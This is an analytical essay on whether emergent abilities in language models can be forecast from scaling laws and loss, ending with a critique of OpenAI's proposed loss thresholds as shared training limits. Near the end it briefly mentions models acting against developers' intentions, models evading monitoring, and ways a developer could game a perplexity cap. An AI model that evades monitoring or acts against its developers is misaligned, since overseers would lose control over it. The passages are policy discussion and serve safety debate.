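### Early forecasts of ability

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known advance prediction. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The formula was

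average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training computation and α and k are constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plotted the result for only one group, the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that four others were almost as good, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

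This forecast was impressive, but it did not predict the emergence of a new ability. The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, so it excludes abilities that smaller models appear to lack. In the same report, GPT-4 did well on the Hindsight Neglect task, on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

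Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder problem, using only models that still scored near chance. Their method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt.
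2. Repeat this with different amounts of data. The more examples there are, the earlier the improvement starts.
3. Fit a curve to this shift and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

A curve fitted to a 3-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to within 0.1 nats on all four benchmarks tested, and often much more closely.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is wide, though. Snell and colleagues also predicted when models like Llama 2 would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They predicted this would happen at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold increase in size. Nobody could check the APPS forecast, because Meta released no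 larger Llama 2.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public scores for 77 models from 21 families instead of training new models. One combined score accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models on standard benchmarks, and three accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the main score rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. They then fitted S-curves linking these scores to performance on harder tasks, including some on Wei's list of emergent abilities. Curves fitted to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted the performance of stronger models well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes this method as more accurate than predicting from computation or parameter counts.

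The method has a built-in advantage over those rivals because it uses the stronger model's own scores on easier tests. For a model that doesn't exist yet, someone would first have to predict those scores from compute, which adds another source of error. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves and committed to checking them against future models, which is good practice whether or not the predictions hold.

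### How forecasting has fared since

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) held out the result of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and tried to predict it from models that used less computation. The forecasts were useful as long as the largest of these models used at least about a hundredth of the 12-billion-parameter model's computation. The table compares this with the earlier results. "Lead" is the predicted model's computation divided by that of the largest model in the fit.

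| What the forecasters predicted | Did smaller models already show the ability? | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's coding score (OpenAI) | yes | 1,000 times |
| Pythia-12B's pass rate | yes | about 100 times |
| Accuracy on 12 benchmarks (Krajewski and colleagues) | yes | up to 6.7 times |
| Start of improvement on MMLU (Snell and colleagues) | no | 4.3 times |
| Start of improvement on GSM8K (Snell and colleagues) | barely | 3.9 times |
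| Start of improvement on CoLA, a grammar test (Snell and colleagues) | no | 2.3 times |
| Start of improvement on CommonsenseQA (Snell and colleagues) | no | 1.9 times |

The method of Snell and colleagues can predict a threshold in advance, but by less than a typical step between model generations. A developer can therefore use it to anticipate a threshold in the next model only if that model is a modest step up.

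Forecasts also fail more often than a list of successes suggests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in the smooth, predictable way that the study's formula assumes. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was very noisy or rose suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experimental setup. For example, CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The 39% figure somewhat understates how many tasks were predictable, because a sudden rise counts as unpredictable even if an S-curve would have fitted it. Still, a researcher who reports one successful forecast should say how many tasks were candidates.

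*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used thousands of models released from 2022 to 2026 to estimate how high the better models score for a given amount of pretraining computation. It then checked whether later models stayed within that limit. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of what the fit implied. In mathematics, the limit kept rising because models could do more with the same computation each year. A threshold in FLOPs for a mathematical skill would therefore go out of date.

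AI models have begun to make such forecasts themselves. In a worked example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model used the early part of a training run and its settings to predict eight later values of the loss. The average error was 0.045, and all eight values fell inside its 80% intervals. Without the settings, the error was 0.58. But an accurate loss forecast isn't enough to predict which abilities will come with that loss.

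### Forecasting each run separately

If the timing of an ability depends on the seed, a forecast from model size alone can't be exact. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the timing in each run from the model's internals. He trained two-layer models on an artificial language and watched for induction heads, circuits whose first part attends to the previous token and forms before the whole circuit works. In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, the circuit began to work between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the first part passed a set strength.

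Howe turned this into a fixed rule: the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. He recorded the rule publicly before training new models. It was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new language. The window is 300 steps wide and the original runs were spread over 1,750 steps, so luck is unlikely to explain these results.

He also trained models that couldn't develop the ability, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, so any alarm in these models was false. At first there were no false alarms. Then he designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could never develop induction heads. Requiring a second signal in the models' behaviour fixed this. Few forecasters test for false alarms, but the test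 matters because a forecaster who predicts jumps everywhere will also predict every real one.

The fixed delay did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) or the batch size more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, under which the ability appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The rule held in all five new runs, but it is much less precise than the old one. For an alarm at step 5,500, the predicted window is nearly 1,400 steps wide.

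Howe's results also show why a forecast should state how far in advance it was made. A rule based on the training loss ranked the 30 runs just as accurately, but it typically gave only 50 steps' notice, and by then the change was already under way.

Howe overlooks the ten seeds in PolyPythias when he argues that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds because they include only one run per configuration. The PolyPythias checkpoints are too far apart to test forecasts about induction heads, which form at around step 1,000, but they might work for abilities that appear later. Howe's evidence comes from one researcher and very small models. The method also requires knowing which circuit to watch, and nobody knows that for most abilities that matter.

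### A reporting standard

Anyone who claims a threshold should publish the following:

1. A dated prediction, written before the test, with a location and a tolerance. For example, accuracy on three-digit addition will pass 50% between 2 × 10²² and 6 × 10²² FLOPs. If the claim is that the rise is sharp, the prediction should also state its width.
2. A fixed scoring rule, including the questions, prompts, marking program and cut-off. If the location is a loss, this includes the text and tokenizer.
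3. Every task tested, with the results for all of them and every prediction that failed.
4. Several seeds at the sizes around the threshold, with a separate result for each run.
5. A second model family trained on different data, with its own prediction made in advance.
6. The checkpoints, along with the models' answers and token probabilities, so that other people can rescore them.
7. A rival forecast from a smooth curve, judged by the same rule.

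Ten seeds at each size is a reasonable target. If all ten runs fail at one size and all ten succeed at the next, the true success rates are probably below 26% and above 74%. With one run at each size, the same pattern shows only that the rates are probably below 95% and above 5%.

A correct prediction is stronger evidence when its tolerance is narrower. Suppose informed people would have put the threshold anywhere in a hundredfold range of computation. The threefold window in the example covers 24% of that range on a logarithmic scale, so a lucky guess would succeed about one time in four, and a correct prediction has a Bayes factor of at most about 4. Two correct predictions in separate families have a combined factor of about 18, provided the second wasn't copied from the first. A tenfold window would cover half the range, which would reduce the factor for a single correct prediction to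 only 2.

Howe's paper comes closest to this standard. His successes are easier to trust because he also reports his failures. These include a wrong prediction that the alarm would go off in models with no repetition in their training data, and four occasions when results met conditions he had set in advance for giving up on an idea.

### What is possible at the largest scale

Nobody will train a frontier model ten times to see how often it learns a skill. Van der Wal and colleagues trained no models larger than 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention another group that trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, but that group hasn't released the checkpoints.

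When training data grow in proportion to model size, the compute needed for training grows with the square of that size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. A laboratory that does a single large run can therefore also train a model a tenth of the size with ten different seeds for about 10% more compute.

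Such runs can mislead if researchers don't tune them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tried random training settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A poorly tuned small model followed by a well-tuned larger one could easily look like a threshold. Small models' greater sensitivity to training settings also suggests that they may exaggerate how much large models vary.

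Even well-tuned small runs can't reliably predict the behavior of much larger models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to different samples of 128 runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. The researchers also warn that models with equal loss may not have equal ability if their training data differ. Small experiments are therefore better at showing that a mechanism exists, or that a supposed threshold changes with the random seed, than at locating a threshold in a model a thousand times larger.

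Secrecy is easier to work around than cost. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training computation or data, and its charts show computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders can use such a chart to judge how steep a rise was and how far ahead the forecast reached. They can't tell whether another company's models change at the same place, because the chart doesn't give the actual amount of computation.

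A company could also prove that it made a prediction in advance while keeping the prediction secret until the model is released. Before training, it would publish a hash of the file containing the prediction. A hash is a short code calculated from the file that doesn't reveal its contents but would change if anyone edited it. After releasing the model, the company would publish the file, and anyone could check that it matches the hash. The company should do this for every prediction and commit to publishing all of them, since otherwise it could reveal only the ones that came true. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register performance predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped the rest of the field would do the same.

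## Applying the tests to OpenAI's loss thresholds

OpenAI published a looser forecast in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of its models and named a range of losses in which he expects new abilities. He builds on the idea that a model's abilities depend on its loss, whatever its size. Du, Zeng and colleagues had tested that idea under more controlled conditions in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

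### A threshold at 2.2

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer, and tested saved checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, the three models fell on roughly one curve. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar Chinese tests, scores stayed at their lowest level until the loss had dropped to about 2.2, then began to rise.

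This design separates loss from size, which the plots by Wei and colleagues could not do. Here, a small model late in training and a large one early in training had about the same score when they had the same loss. However, the curve bends rather than jumps.

To check whether the scoring rule caused the bend, Du and colleagues rescored the multiple-choice tests with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did, so the cutoff in the accuracy score didn't create the bend. But a model that had just learned to answer with a letter would show the same bend on all three measures. Learning to answer with a letter can't explain the bend on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a number, but the evidence there comes from exact match, which gives no partial credit.

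Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. OpenAI measured GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 on computer code, which is much easier to predict than prose, so the lower number doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 is far beyond the threshold.

### What Pachocki published

OpenAI's data cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

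| Loss | Model | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | effective reasoning in written steps |
| below 0.8 | later models | major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | not named | solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further abilities, not specified |

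Most of these rows describe things that happened together. An OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems. The last row is a forecast, which Pachocki bases on extending recent progress. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him on the new abilities: "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He also makes the causal claim that surprising abilities arise mainly through better compression of text.

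杨's retelling describes the list as a match between leaps in ability and loss thresholds. This is a stronger claim than Pachocki made, since he didn't say that an ability changes sharply at 0.8 or 0.76. The stronger claim is still worth testing because it is an easy inference to make, and anyone who wants to set a limit at one of these values has a reason to make it.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the measure that he acknowledged. Laboratories can't easily compare their losses. A loss doesn't correspond to any practical test of what a model can do, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some of what programmers write can't be foreseen.

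### Were the abilities matched to losses in advance?

Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss holds for the first four rows of the table. OpenAI trained the models, found out what they could do, and then published their losses beside their abilities. If a model with a loss of 0.79 had been the first to solve a famous problem, the table would list 0.79 and look just as convincing.

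Pachocki was also free to choose which abilities to list. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at programming, and another author might have put programming in GPT-4's row.

He published the last row before any model had reached that range, so it is the only part of the list that new data could contradict. That makes its wording important.

### Thirteen models and four labels

Only four loss levels are matched to an ability, although thirteen models would be a reasonable number for fitting a curve. Loss fell over these four years while abilities grew, so the abilities would line up just as well with release dates or training budgets. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would help, especially if two models had the same loss but used very different amounts of computation.

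Locating a threshold also requires knowing the loss of the last model that lacked the ability. Without that, "about 0.76" is only a lower bound on the threshold for mathematics, which could be much higher. The rows for 0.8 and 0.76 may describe the same event, since both include mathematics. Cotra and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, a model series gets from 0.80 to 0.76 in three months.

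The scoring rule can also produce a sudden jump. An open problem is either solved or not, so success on long proofs can rise steeply for the same reason as exact match on long answers. If a proof takes 200 steps and errors are independent, raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99.5% raises the success rate from about 2% to 37%. Mathematicians would rightly call that a breakthrough, but the model could have improved gradually. OpenAI could check this by having the older models attempt the same problems and recording how far each attempt got before its first error.

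### Could the measurement have shaped the curve?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same tokenizer, but GPT-4o used a newer one, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the switch. Suppose the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. The model's total loss on a file stays the same, so the average loss per token rises, by about 0.048 at GPT-4's level. That is more than the difference between GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and GPT-4.5's of about 0.876. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden a good deal of progress before 2026. It could not have caused the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again then, to one that splits the same code into more tokens.

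The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Ord also points out that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved more on code than on anything else.

A small test set adds less random error to comparisons between models than one might expect. Every model is tested on the same files, so an unusually hard file raises all of their losses and its effect mostly cancels out. Leaks are a more serious risk. Programmers copy code, so a file can be held out of training while a near-duplicate stays in. If a tenth of the test set resembled code that only the newer models had seen, and their loss on that tenth was 0.2 instead of 0.9, their average loss would fall by 0.07, the distance from 0.76 to the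 middle of Pachocki's window. There is no evidence that this happened, but OpenAI could rule it out by measuring the same models on code written after the last of them finished training.

The window also contains the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, which is the loss at which a model's perplexity is exactly 2. Pachocki does not build a theory on this match, and it should not count as evidence of a threshold, because a tokenizer that split the same code into 3% more tokens would lower a model's loss from 0.70 to 0.68 without improving the model.

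### Does the same loss mean the same ability?

For Du and colleagues' models it roughly did, but those models shared a training recipe and had no further training after pretraining. OpenAI's models do. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared their losses with Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the figures:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
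|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gain at nearly equal losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Loss seems to matter when the later training is similar, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points and neither is a reasoning model, but this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

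Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast ability changes at a given loss. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model (the model as it stands after pretraining), adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted

ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

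The last term was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75%.

If OpenAI's models behave similarly, any loss threshold for an ability will soon be out of date. Improvements in loss account for about 6.4 of the 13.3 points gained each year, and other progress accounts for the remaining 6.9. A year of other progress therefore adds slightly more than a year of progress in loss, so an ability that first appears at a loss of 0.76 this year might appear next year in a model whose loss is no better than last year's.

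Ivanov's result also bears on Ord's second doubt. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, and the estimate hardly changed. That makes it less likely that measuring loss on code is misleading in general, though OpenAI's particular set of code could still be misleading.

The 52% figure is a rough estimate. It comes from only nineteen models, many of them from the same few developers. The estimate shifted more when Ivanov looked at single laboratories. Although 52% stayed within the error bars, they were based on a handful of models and were so wide that this is weak evidence for the figure. Ivanov is also unsure whether it applies to closed models. His formula, in which loss has a linear effect on scores, explains 90% of the variation in them. This fit shows no sign of a threshold, but the ECI averages over many benchmarks,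 which could hide one.

Another mismatch appeared in February 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the ECI showed no corresponding break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long output, which loss doesn't measure. If they're right, a model could get much better at predicting code without improving as much on tasks where it can already think at length.

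### What an average leaves out

Part of the problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, and some tokens matter much more than others. Most tokens in a program are brackets, repeated names and other things that any recent model predicts well. Suppose one token in a hundred takes reasoning to predict, and a new model raises its probability on those tokens from 0.1 to 0.5. That is a large improvement on the tokens that matter most, but the average loss falls by only 0.016.

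Two models can also have the same loss but different error rates. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest thinly over many others has a loss of 0.69, and if it always writes its most probable token, it will never make a mistake. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in four cases out of five and 0.048 in the fifth. Its loss is also 0.69, but it will get up to a fifth of tokens wrong.

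It is hard to say how big a step is without knowing the floor, which is the loss a perfect predictor would have. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.60, the step from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and a step from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44%. If the floor is 0.30, the two figures are 12% and 15%. Pachocki's caveat about the floor matters because, if the floor is high, equal distances on the chart stand for larger and larger improvements as loss falls. Ability could then seem to take off at low losses even without a threshold.

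### The case for taking it seriously

All the models come from OpenAI, which measured them on one set of text, so differences between laboratories can't have produced the pattern. There is also a plausible mechanism for a threshold. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to represent something about how proofs and programs work, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

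The best evidence may be the long period when loss stayed flat. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same loss, despite being nearly three years apart. Reinforcement learning improved greatly in that time. If it were enough by itself to produce the big mathematical results, they might have come before loss started to fall again, but by Pachocki's account they came afterwards. This is more informative than a steady decline in loss would have been, because we can see what happened while reinforcement learning improved and loss stayed flat, and then what happened once loss fell.

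The timing would be stronger evidence if nothing else had changed in 2026. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used spare computing power it already had. This reasonably explains why the loss fell when it did. It also means that the new mathematical abilities arrived with larger training runs and better methods as well as lower loss, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of them mattered.

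A more defensible version of the claim is that loss limits what later training can bring out. On this view, GPT-4's loss made step-by-step reasoning possible, and o1 was the first model to make full use of it. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 would then not contradict the claim, because both models would be within the same limit. But this version is much harder to refute, since one can explain any missing ability by saying that nobody has trained for it yet.

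OpenAI could test the threshold directly by giving GPT-4.5's base model the same later training as the model that reached 0.76. If the resulting model solves open problems at a loss of 0.876, then a loss of 0.76 wasn't necessary. If it fails where the newer model succeeds, pretraining made the difference, but showing whether the change between the two losses was sharp would require base models with losses in between. Snell and colleagues' method of fine-tuning checkpoints on different amounts of data is a way to look for the same effect with less compute.

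### Turning 0.68 to 0.70 into a test

As it stands, the forecast will almost certainly come true. At the 2026 rate of progress, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 about six weeks later. Something that people call transformative will probably appear in those six months even without a threshold. If the chance of that is 90% without a threshold and 100% with one, a successful forecast favors the threshold by a Bayes factor of only 1.1.

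A useful version doesn't have to name the new ability. It only has to say that more will change inside the window than on either side of it. One could write it like this:

1. The loss is the average on a fixed set of code, measured per byte of text so that the tokenizer doesn't matter. OpenAI converts the window from 0.68–0.70 into these units before training, and publishes a hash of the data set.
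2. OpenAI saves a pretraining run at losses equivalent to 0.76, 0.74, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. Each checkpoint gets the same later training and the same amount of computation for each answer.
3. An outside group chooses 200 hard tasks, with a scoring rule for each, before seeing any results.
4. The forecast is that at least twice as many tasks will pass 50% success between 0.70 and 0.68 as in the average of the other four intervals.
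5. A second run, with a model of a different size, has to show the same excess in the same interval.
6. If either run fails, the claim of a threshold in this window fails too.

Saving one run at several points allows measurements within the window, which may well fall entirely between two released models. The second model size matters because a large and a small model that reach a loss of 0.70 will have used different amounts of computation, as in Du and colleagues' design. If the excess follows the loss in both, computation alone can't explain it.

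Suppose ten tasks pass in a typical interval. If tasks were independent, 20 or more would pass in a particular interval by luck about 0.3% of the time. Real tasks tend to improve together, so the true probability is higher, which is another reason for the second run. A steady climb across successive intervals, such as 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 tasks, would suggest smooth acceleration.

A gradual improvement could also look like a threshold if the analysts pick only tasks that current models fail completely, which they might do because the forecast is about new abilities. Suppose that success on every task rises gradually, and that getting from 5% to 50% takes a fall of 0.05 in loss. A task that starts below 5% at a loss of 0.76 then can't pass 50% until the loss falls to 0.71, so successes would start to accumulate just before the window and inside it. The set should therefore include tasks that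 current models already solve some of the time, and the analysts should simulate the whole procedure with smooth curves before they look at the results.

Some of this is expensive, because later training is a large part of a model's cost and six checkpoints at each of two model sizes would need it twelve times. A smaller version of the test could use a lighter training recipe for every checkpoint, but it might miss abilities that only the full recipe brings out. OpenAI would also have to publish the result even if it were negative, which companies seldom do.

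### A limit doesn't need a threshold

Pachocki's shared limits could be useful even if none of these thresholds exist. Similarly, countries set a blood alcohol limit for drivers even though the risk of a crash rises gradually with every drink. One milestone he suggests for crossing a limit is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on roughly these grounds. They think the unknown floor and the lack of a link to practical tests are problems mainly for deciding when to slow down, and that developers should slow down now in any case. They worry instead that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly if they lifted or broke it. They also find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

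A limit also has to be hard to get around. Ivanov and Larsen and colleagues both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch this, but subtler methods, such as adding training data that worsens predictions on the test set, would be harder to tell apart from honest design choices. Differences between tokenizers also complicate comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token, so Anthropic would reach a shared limit sooner. OpenAI researchers replied that one can adjust for this, and measuring loss per byte would correct for most of the difference.

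Kaplan objects to what a limit would encourage. By his figures, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would track a model's loss together with its overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and its effect on the speed of AI research.

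If Ivanov's rough estimate is right and progress at a fixed loss continues at 52% of the usual rate, a cap on loss would slow progress by about half at best, and by less if companies moved their effort into later training. He notes that a cap could still be worthwhile.

Whether there is a threshold affects where to put the limit and how carefully to approach it. If abilities improve smoothly, limits of 0.72 and 0.70 differ only slightly in risk, and developers can choose whichever is easier to agree on. If abilities change sharply at some unknown loss, a single limit could easily be on the wrong side of that change. Developers would then do better to pause at small, regular steps in loss and test the model at each one. The checkpoints would also supply most of the data the test above requires.
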